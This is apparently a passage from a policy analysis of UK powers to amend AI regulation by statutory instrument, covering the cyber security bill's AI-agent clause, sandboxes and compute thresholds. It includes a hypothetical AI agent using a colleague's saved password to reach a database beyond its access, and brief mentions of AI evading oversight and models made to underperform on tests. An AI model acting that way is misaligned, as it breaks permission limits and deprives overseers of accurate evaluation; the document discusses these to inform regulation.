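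The department defended the powers by telling the Lords committee that relying on Acts to respond to changing cyber threats was so impractical that it "could be considered dangerous". According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29* (2026), Narayan told MPs in committee on 10 February 2026 that the main power, in clause 29, was "not a carte blanche", because ministers could use it only for the bill's purposes and only for activities essential to the country. Ministers cannot use the power to create criminal offences, and any regulations that allow fines must also provide for appeals.

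That debate covered seven clauses at once. Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP, asked how the government would decide when a risk needed a new legal duty rather than new guidance, saying that businesses needed predictability. Narayan replied that the purposes in the bill set a high bar and that ministers would consult deeply. The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, accepted the need for speed and asked for regular reports on how ministers used the powers. The committee agreed to all seven clauses without a vote.

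Spencer's request is relevant to the last row of the table. The bill requires ministers to report on how the law is working, including the regulations they have made under clause 29. It also lets them change by SI what the reports must cover. The Delegated Powers Committee recommended removing that power in its 7th Report of 21 July, and a peer tabled an amendment to do so. The committee's objection seems right, because ministers could add a subject to a report without the power and need it only to take one out. The department had defended the power as a way to add useful subjects, and said both Houses would have to approve any change. The power is a small part of the bill, but it affects the reports Parliament would use to find out what ministers had done with the rest.

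### The clause on AI agents

The original bill did not deal with AI as a separate risk. In February, Spencer moved an amendment that would have told companies, when judging how serious an incident was, to consider whether it involved a new kind of failure in a machine learning system, including one that somebody had prevented in time (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, later proposed a far more drastic amendment. Under it, regulations could have let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems in it, during an emergency, according to *Alex Sobel's amendment* by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

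Narayan took up part of Spencer's idea on 12 October, when he said the government was considering how the bill could deal with near misses and the risk of losing control of AI systems. The government tabled an AI clause a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government presented the clause as a limited measure for learning how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing repeats, and said regulations and consultation with industry would follow.

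The clause leaves its central terms, "AI agent" and a loss of "oversight or control", to be defined in regulations. Official descriptions of these terms already differ. The Cabinet Office described AI agents as systems that can perform complex tasks with little human supervision, and loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Narayan's statement referred to agents that behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions, which happens far more often than AI systems evading oversight. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls agents "small, specialised pieces of software that can make decisions". Under that description, a simple scheduling program might be an agent, and a large general model working alone might not.

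Suppose an electricity company asks an AI agent to plan maintenance work. The agent lacks access to one database, so it uses a colleague's saved password and finishes the plan. A supervisor notices the next morning, and no customer loses power. Under Narayan's description, this is an incident because the agent went beyond its instructions. Under the Cabinet Office's, it probably is not, unless the agent hid what it had done. Regulations could include or exclude such cases, and that choice would decide whether companies report a few events a year or several a week.

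Ministers' choice of definition is limited, because after Liberty's case they cannot give a word a meaning it will not bear. A definition of "AI agent" that covered an ordinary spam filter might fail for that reason. But judges could apply the ordinary meaning of "serious" in Liberty's case, whereas "AI agent" is a recent technical term that people use loosely, so a court would have much less basis for rejecting a minister's definition of it.

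### Does the clause reach foreign AI developers?

In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that a clause in a UK bill would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and punish those that refused. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, its developer could fall under the bill as a "critical supplier". Smith thought this could slow the arrival of new models in a country with no general-purpose model developer of its own.

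Much of the bill's reach over foreign companies was there before the AI clause. *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the bill covers companies providing the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. Under clause 30 of the original bill, regulations could impose duties on suppliers inside or outside the UK, and clause 31 let regulators carry out inspections and tests. The bill as it stood in November 2025 could therefore already have covered a foreign developer. The October clause adds AI agents and loss of control to the subjects the rules can cover.

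The bill would not cover every developer whose model a power company uses. To count as a critical supplier, a developer must supply an essential or digital service provider and rely on network and information systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be able to disrupt the service, with a likely significant impact on the economy or daily life. A chatbot that helps office staff write emails would fail this last part of the test, while an AI system that decides how to route electricity could pass it. Open-weight models are a less clear case, because an energy company can download and run one without any continuing relationship with the developer, and it is doubtful whether the developer is then supplying anything.

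Smith is therefore right that the bill can reach foreign developers, but wrong to suggest that it reaches them all. The government's description of the bill as narrow is accurate for now, but that could soon change. As hospitals and utilities give AI agents more of their work, more developers will meet the test without any change in the law. Once a company is a regulated person, ministers can give it binding directions on national security grounds without an SI, and it can be fined up to £17 million or 10% of turnover if it does not comply.

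Her evidence for the cost is weaker. She cites Centre for the Governance of AI research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The UK has never had an AI Act or a rule like the new clause, so the 7% must have other causes. Developers seem to hold back somewhat more models where the rules are heavier, but the figures don't establish that the rules were the reason.

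Smith's complaint about scrutiny is better founded. The government tabled the clause on 19 October, at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, and they debated it a week later. Two Lords committees had already reported on the bill, the Constitution Committee on 1 July and the Delegated Powers Committee three months before the government tabled the clause. The minister did not reply to the Constitution Committee until 20 October, the day after the clause was tabled. Her second letter to the committee is dated 30 October in UK Parliament's list, four days after the debate.

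Smith expected the Lords debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the clause. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, but in the same kind of time-limited debate that England and Fox had criticised in March. In early December the bill still did not have Royal Assent, so ministers could not make regulations under it.

### Sandboxes in the Regulating for Growth Bill

The fourth power would instead relax rules, through a sandbox. In a sandbox, companies try out a product in real conditions for a limited time, while a regulator watches and some of the usual rules are relaxed. In October 2025 the government proposed a sandbox for AI, the AI Growth Lab, which would temporarily switch off or adjust particular regulations. The government now plans to take sandbox powers in a Regulating for Growth Bill.

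A sandbox covering several areas of law would need some form of Henry VIII power, because it would have to relax rules in Acts, even if only for six months and for one company. The significance of that power would depend on which Acts it covered, how long a company could stay in the scheme, and whether Parliament excluded any protections from it. A hospital testing an AI system that reads scans might need relief from one rule on medical devices. The same wording in a bill could also allow relief from equality or data protection law, which would be a much more serious step.

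Parliament's usual checks are also poorly suited to a sandbox. If each trial needed an affirmative SI, approval could take longer than some trials last, but letting ministers approve trials without one would give Parliament no vote on which companies the law applied to in full.

### Updating a line or making policy

Very few of these powers only let ministers update an existing threshold. The clearest examples are the powers in the cyber bill to raise maximum fines with inflation, which a minister could hardly use to change policy. Setting the level at which companies must report an incident is close to a technical update when it means choosing, say, how many customers must lose service, but it is a policy decision when the incident is an AI agent exceeding its instructions, because there is no settled view of what should count.

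| Power | Updates a line | Makes policy |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act, section 216A | Threshold conditions, once ministers have chosen a measure | Which AI services are covered, and their duties |
| Children's access | The age limit | Services, features, restrictions and enforcement |
| Cyber bill, general powers | Incident thresholds; fines, for inflation | New sectors and new security duties |
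| Cyber bill, AI clause | Little, until regulations define the terms | What an "AI agent" is, and what counts as losing control |
| Sandboxes, as planned | Perhaps the length of a trial | Which rules to relax, and for whom |

The government can draft tighter powers when it wants to. The amendments that introduced section 216A also created a register for people convicted of child cruelty. The Act lists the offences and sets their age limits. Ministers may add an offence or loosen an age limit but may not remove an offence, so they can change the register's thresholds only to cover more offenders.

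Another amendment in the same batch lets the law change without a new SI. When a child dies, Ofcom can order online services to preserve the child's data. Ministers decide by regulations which kinds of service automatically receive such an order, and they want these to include the ones most popular with children. Popularity changes too fast for a fixed list, so the amendment allows an ambulatory reference, meaning that the regulations can refer to an outside document, including any later changes to it. If the regulations refer to a research organisation's list of popular services, the law changes whenever the list does. The cyber bill also allows regulations to refer to other documents. An AI rule could use the same device to follow a published test of capability, but whoever publishes the test could then change the law without a vote.

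### The call for an AI Act

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called on the government to bring in an AI Bill instead. The Bill would create a new regulator, ban the most dangerous uses of AI, regulate other uses according to risk, and set strong penalties. The committee's inquiry held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. It found that the laws that apply to AI are "patchy and confused", that no single body coordinates the many regulators involved, and that large developers are too free to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. The government had two months to respond.

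The four powers would address few of the committee's concerns. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause, and facial recognition in public places. None of these is mainly a problem of online content, children's access or cyber security. Section 216A might help with the committee's other main example, sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, because making them can be a crime.

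A compute threshold would not help much either. Facial recognition and prisoner profiling run on models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, and they are dangerous because of where people use them. An Act of the kind the committee wants would need a list of prohibited and high-risk uses that someone keeps up to date. The bill Labour promised in 2024 was about a few companies and their largest models, where a compute or capability threshold makes more sense. If the government tried to meet both demands in one AI Bill, Parliament would have to decide separately how ministers could change the list and the threshold.

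## Would a power to amend AI thresholds by regulation work, and how could it be drafted?

A power to amend an AI threshold by statutory instrument (SI) would let ministers correct the number within weeks if officials already knew what it should be. Officials usually don't know this, and in the UK cases choosing a threshold or definition normally took far longer than getting it through Parliament. A loosely drafted power would also let a minister disable the Act by setting the threshold very high. Tighter drafting can prevent that, and some alternatives would reduce how often ministers need an SI.

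### The case for the power

The main argument for such a power is that AI changes quickly. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), compute thresholds and export lists can become too loose if an old technology turns out to pose new risks, or too strict if the controlled item becomes available to anyone. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) placed models trained with 10^26 to 10^27 operations (FLOPs) above the frontier, and no developer had officially reported one that large. By July 2026, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10^26. An Act written in 2024 to cover only models larger than any then built would now cover models on sale.

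The government made a related argument for its cyber security bill. According to the department's memorandum, published by UK Parliament, companies need time to comply with new security rules, and the months Parliament spends on a bill add to that time.

The second argument is expertise. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues preferred continuous assessment by a permanent body. Its staff would build up knowledge of how compute relates to capability, which a committee that meets only occasionally cannot do. A minister with an SI power can act on such a body's advice when it arrives, whereas MPs and peers would have to wait for a bill.

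Mistakes are also likely, because legislators have to pick a number before they know which models are dangerous. Erben and colleagues thought the EU's figure of 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and recommended 10^26. In the UK, a one-sentence SI could make a correction like that.

### The case against it

A change that looks technical can contain a policy decision. Heim and Koessler give the example of cheaper chips, which let more companies afford to train models above the threshold without making those models less dangerous. A regulator who raises the threshold to spare those companies accepts more risk for society. Better algorithms make the choice harder because a given capability then needs less compute. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but it also lets small firms and universities reach that capability, which is a reason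 to raise it. A minister who changes the figure by SI would be deciding how much risk to accept and who should bear the cost.

Each change would also attract lobbying. France and Germany pressed the European Commission to raise its threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision. If the Commission had raised the threshold, outsiders could not easily have told which argument had persuaded it. By April 2026 it had neither updated the threshold nor committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*), so a power to amend can attract lobbying without producing updates.

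Developers would face uncertainty too. Erben and colleagues estimated that a large training run takes two to six months, so a threshold could change during one. They suggested that regulators publish non-binding projected ranges for future thresholds so that companies could plan. Leaving an outdated threshold in place also creates uncertainty, because developers expect it to change but don't know when.

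The power would also pass to later governments, which could use it in ways that nobody envisaged when Parliament debated it. England and Fox gave the same warning about the 2026 online safety powers. A minister who disliked an AI Act could raise its threshold to 10^30, about 2,000 times the largest known training run, which would leave the Act on the statute book but applying to no one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued instead that updating the number would not solve the problem, however well a regulator did it. They accepted that the law often relies on proxies, but thought training compute was becoming a bad one. In late 2024 OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many larger models at coding and maths. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both.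 Ball and Ramakrishnan thought the small models had almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. A compute threshold low enough to cover them would also cover harmless models that used as much compute.

This objection is strong against a law that relies on compute alone. It is weaker if the threshold only decides which developers must notify a regulator and test their models, which is all Heim and Koessler wanted it to do. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) records that researchers still disagree about the objection.

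### Changing 10^26: four routes compared

Suppose a UK Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government's AI Security Institute then finds that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations can carry out serious cyber attacks without expert help, and the minister wants to lower the threshold to 10^25.

The minister would have to follow the procedure set by the Act, which could be negative, draft affirmative or made affirmative. If the Act gave no power to make an SI, the change would need a bill.

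The table compares each delay with METR's 3.6-month doubling time for the length of software task that AI models can complete. Over a delay of *m* months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6). The times in Parliament are those of the UK's 2024 export controls (21 days), its first investment screening definitions (58 days) and the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (169 days). The last two columns add preparation time, either the two weeks spent preparing the 2012 drug ban or the ten months officials spent on the investment screening definitions.

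| Route | Days in Parliament before taking effect | Growth in that time | Growth with 2 weeks' preparation | Growth with 10 months' preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made affirmative | 0 | None | 1.1-fold | 6.6-fold |
| Negative | 21 | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 7.6-fold |
| Draft affirmative | 58 | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold | 9.6-fold |
| New Act | 169 | 2.9-fold | 3.2-fold | 19-fold |

AI capability would grow far less during two weeks' preparation followed by the slowest SI procedure than during ten months' preparation followed by the fastest. Preparation also caused most of the delay to the Online Safety Act thresholds, which took 16 months from Royal Assent to legal effect. At METR's rate, capability would have grown about 22-fold in that time. Parliament's 70 days account for a factor of 1.6, and work by Ofcom and ministers accounts for nearly all of the remaining factor of 14.

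The row for a new Act understates the time needed, because it leaves out the wait for a place in the government's legislative programme. The three-year wait for the cyber security bill would be ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. That figure is useful only as a sign that the wait matters more than the debates.

METR's measure tracks the length of software tasks, not danger, and a compute threshold goes out of date more slowly than one based on task length. At fivefold growth a year, the compute used in frontier training runs would grow about 1.3-fold in eight weeks and ninefold in 16 months. The routes rank the same on either measure.

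Officials could do much of the preparation before a change is needed. They could settle how developers count compute, keep an up-to-date forecast of how many models each possible number would cover, and consult once a year on a range of numbers instead of a single one. A minister could then choose a figure within that range without starting again. Officials could also allow for future growth when proposing numbers. Erben and colleagues calculated that a threshold meant to last six months should allow for twofold growth in training runs. If the SI takes another two months to pass, the allowance rises to about threefold.

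### A possible clause

The invented clause below, in simplified language, would give ministers the power with most of the safeguards that researchers and parliamentary critics have suggested.

> (1) This Act applies to any AI model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, counted under Schedule 1.
>
> (2) The Secretary of State may by regulations amend that number or Schedule 1, but only to keep this Act applying to the most capable models.
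>
> (3) The number may not be more than ten times, or less than one tenth of, the number in force 12 months earlier.
>
> (4) Regulations that raise the number need approval in draft by both Houses. Regulations that lower it are subject to the negative procedure.
>
> (5) The Secretary of State must first obtain and publish the advice of the AI Security Institute, and must give reasons for departing from it.
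>
> (6) Every six months the Secretary of State must publish a decision to change or keep the number, with reasons.
>
> (7) In an emergency, regulations may lower the number at once without new advice. They lapse after 40 days unless both Houses approve them, and after 12 months in any case.
>
> (8) Regulations under this section may not change any duty in this Act, or this section.

### Purpose and criteria

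The purpose matters because the same evidence can justify either raising or lowering the threshold. If the aim is to watch the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats 10^26 as a figure that should increase so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. Without a stated purpose, a minister could choose whichever aim supported the threshold they already preferred.

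The courts could also enforce a stated purpose. After the rulings on legal aid and protest law, a minister who used the power for an unrelated aim would probably lose in court. The drawbacks are that a purpose adds a ground for legal challenge and that Parliament might choose the wrong one. The invented clause follows Erben and colleagues, so it would not allow the change in the cyber attack example if the efficient model were dangerous in one respect but not among the most capable overall. Parliament could widen the purpose to cover dangerous abilities, but lowering the threshold to 10^25 would also bring in dozens of other models.

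Criteria can narrow ministers' choice further. Heim and Koessler would have regulators consider better knowledge of which models are risky, gains in algorithmic efficiency, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society has adapted. They criticised the EU's criteria for leaving out improved knowledge and social adaptation. They also objected to the mention of hardware efficiency, which affects who can afford to train a model but not how dangerous it is. A UK Act should also say whether ministers may weigh the cost to business. If so, they would have to defend that judgment openly instead of describing the change as purely technical.

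### Limits on size and direction

The tenfold limit would stop a minister from disabling the Act with a single SI. Raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^30 would take four SIs over three years, each needing a vote in both Houses. The limit is measured against the threshold in force 12 months earlier because a limit on each SI would let a minister make several in a row. It would leave enough room for the threshold to keep pace with training runs growing fivefold a year. But on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls more than tenfold a year, and a minister who wanted to lower the threshold that fast would need a new Act.

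The two procedures differ because a delay in lowering the threshold could do more harm than a delay in raising it. A late increase leaves some companies doing unnecessary paperwork for a few more weeks, but a developer could release a dangerous open-weight model that nobody can recall before ministers lower the threshold. A reasonable objection is that lowering the threshold puts legal duties on new companies, and Parliament usually expects a vote on that, as in the cyber security bill. Using the draft affirmative procedure for both raising and lowering the threshold would meet this objection. It would add about five weeks, a modest delay if the Act also has an emergency route.

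### Advice and review

Published advice makes it harder for a minister to give way to lobbying unnoticed. In the Online Safety Act, Parliament made the mistake of asking Ofcom about the spread of content and not about harm. An AI Act should ask for advice on the capabilities that matter, and set a deadline. Ofcom's advice took 126 days, long enough for METR's measure of AI capability to more than double, so it would be better for the institute to publish advice regularly than to wait for the minister to ask.

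The AI Security Institute has the technical staff for the job, but it belongs to the government and relies on developers to give it access to their models. Parliament would have to let it demand information about training compute. It would also have to set out the Institute's role in the Act and protect its right to publish. Otherwise a minister could put pressure on its officials before the advice appeared. The consultation duty in the cyber security bill has a similar weakness, because ministers must consult only the people they consider appropriate. An AI Act could require them to consult academics and civil society groups as well as developers.

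Researchers differ on how often to review the threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends at least once a year, Erben and colleagues suggest twice a year, and Heim and Koessler suggest at least every couple of months. On METR's measure, capability grows tenfold in a year, threefold in six months and 1.5-fold in two months. Reviews every two months would track this growth most closely, but officials would barely finish one before starting the next, and developers would not know how long the current threshold would last. A review every six months seems a fair compromise.

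A duty to review does not guarantee a change. The European Commission has a duty to amend its threshold when necessary, but has not amended it. The clause therefore requires the minister to publish a decision with reasons, even if the threshold stays the same. Erben and colleagues mentioned another safeguard, a minimum period between changes, which would give developers stability but delay the correction of a mistake.

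### Urgent changes that expire

The emergency route copies the temporary drug bans. The minister could act on the day the institute found the dangerous model, and the government would have to justify a permanent change before the temporary one expired.

AI developers would need longer to comply than drug sellers do. The Act could allow for this by requiring only notification and access for testing until Parliament had approved the emergency change. The Act would also need a transitional rule for models already in training, which could lead developers to start large runs early so that the old threshold applied to them.

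Ministers might use the emergency route repeatedly to avoid the ordinary one. Parliament could bar a second emergency change on the same grounds unless both Houses had first voted for it.

### Keeping duties and measures out of the power

Under the ban on changing duties, a minister could change who is covered but not what they must do. After lowering the threshold, for example, the minister could not add a licensing system without a fresh decision by Parliament. The ban would also stop the minister from lightening duties, so if the threshold fell to 10^24, university groups and start-ups might owe the same duties as the largest companies. A separate power to reduce duties for small developers, with its own consultation and vote, would deal with that.

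The clause also prevents regulations from changing its own safeguards. The cyber security bill, as introduced, shows the risk, because it would let ministers amend the procedure for issuing a code of practice. The government's memorandum says that ministers could use this power if the 40-day period for Parliament to consider a draft code became unworkable. Both Houses would have to approve the change, but it could reduce their scrutiny of later codes.

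The rules for counting computation should be subject to the same controls as the threshold itself, because changing them can have the same effect. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one system, the total could be counted as 10^26 or 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommended counting only the largest component model, which gives 10^25, and changing the rule if companies began to exploit it. If a minister switched to adding the models together, the effect on that system would be the same as lowering the threshold tenfold. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised the harder case of a model that keeps learning after release. If the law counted all the computation used to run it, almost any popular model would eventually pass the threshold.

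This clause would require a new Act to replace compute with a capability test. The choice of measure affects how developers behave, and Parliament should debate those effects in a bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that if dangerous abilities triggered legal duties, companies would have a reason not to look for them. Heim and Koessler added that developers could choose easy tests or make a model underperform. The clause will look too strict if compute becomes useless as a measure, as Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it might. Ministers could still use capability tests within the duties that apply to models already above the compute threshold.

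### A formula in the Act

A formula would update the threshold without any statutory instrument. The simplest example is the relative threshold that Kumar and Manning tested, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. They estimated that it would cover 6 to 35 new models each year (90% range).

The formula's weakness is that one company could change which models the law covers. With the largest known run at 5 × 10^26, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If a developer then completed a run ten times larger, every model below 5 × 10^26 would drop out of the law. Erben and colleagues warned that leading developers might disclose or withhold information to move the threshold, and that other companies could not plan. They suggested using the overall growth trend of frontier models instead of the single largest run, which would make the formula steadier.

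Parliament could avoid the disclosure problem by writing a timetable into the Act, so that everyone knows the threshold in advance. For example, the threshold could start at 10^26 operations and rise fivefold each year. But if such a timetable had started in February 2025, the threshold would have reached almost 10^27 by July 2026. That was about twice the size of the largest run known at the time, so the law would have covered no publicly known model. Heim and Koessler thought regulators should be able to correct even a moving threshold.

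"Effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, would in theory keep a formula tied to capability. Heim and Koessler advised against using it in regulation, because researchers don't agree on how to measure it and outsiders cannot easily check the result.

### Thresholds based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expected such a threshold to need changing much less often, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. They also thought legislators who are not technical experts could follow a spending figure more easily.

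A company threshold also covers risks that a model threshold misses because they come from the company's conduct rather than from a model. A developer might guard its algorithms badly and let a foreign government steal them, or fail to vet staff who then sabotage its safety systems. The law would also not have to define a "new" model, which is difficult because developers constantly adjust existing ones.

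Companies might split their spending between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answered that company, labour and banking law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They took more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. They still thought frontier companies would need rules of their own, but admitted that they had no very good answer for other developers. A small laboratory that trained an efficient model on a modest budget, as in the cyber attack example, would fall outside the law.

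Their definition is also vaguely drafted. It refers to models with reasoning comparable to "typical human cognition", a phrase that would invite the kind of litigation that followed the attempt to redefine "serious disruption". A UK Act could avoid this with a mixed test, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered. A company would be covered once it had trained one model above 10^26 operations, and the duties would then apply to all its work. An outdated threshold would matter less under this test, because a large developer would still be covered when it released a small but capable model.

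### Rules made by a regulator

Parliament could instead let a regulator set the threshold. The Financial Conduct Authority already makes binding rules for financial firms without an SI or a vote in Parliament. An AI regulator could monitor the evidence continuously. Erben and colleagues favoured this arrangement, but accepted that it would need substantial staff and strong transparency rules. It would also move the decision away from ministers, who have an interest in attracting AI companies to the UK.

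If a regulator set the threshold, MPs and peers would lose even the weak control they have over statutory instruments (SIs). The Act could limit this loss by letting the regulator choose only within a fixed band, such as 10^25 to 10^27, and requiring an SI to go outside it. The UK would also need to create the regulator or expand an existing one, and expert bodies are not always quick, as Ofcom's delays with the online safety register show.

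A regulator could also bring individual models under the law, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act. In the cyber attack example, it could designate the one dangerous model within days, and every other model below 10^26 would stay outside the law. Erben and colleagues noted that a compute threshold does not have to be perfect if this second route exists. Designation works only for models that the regulator already knows about, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. But it would remove the most urgent reason for changing the threshold, giving ministers time to consult on any change.
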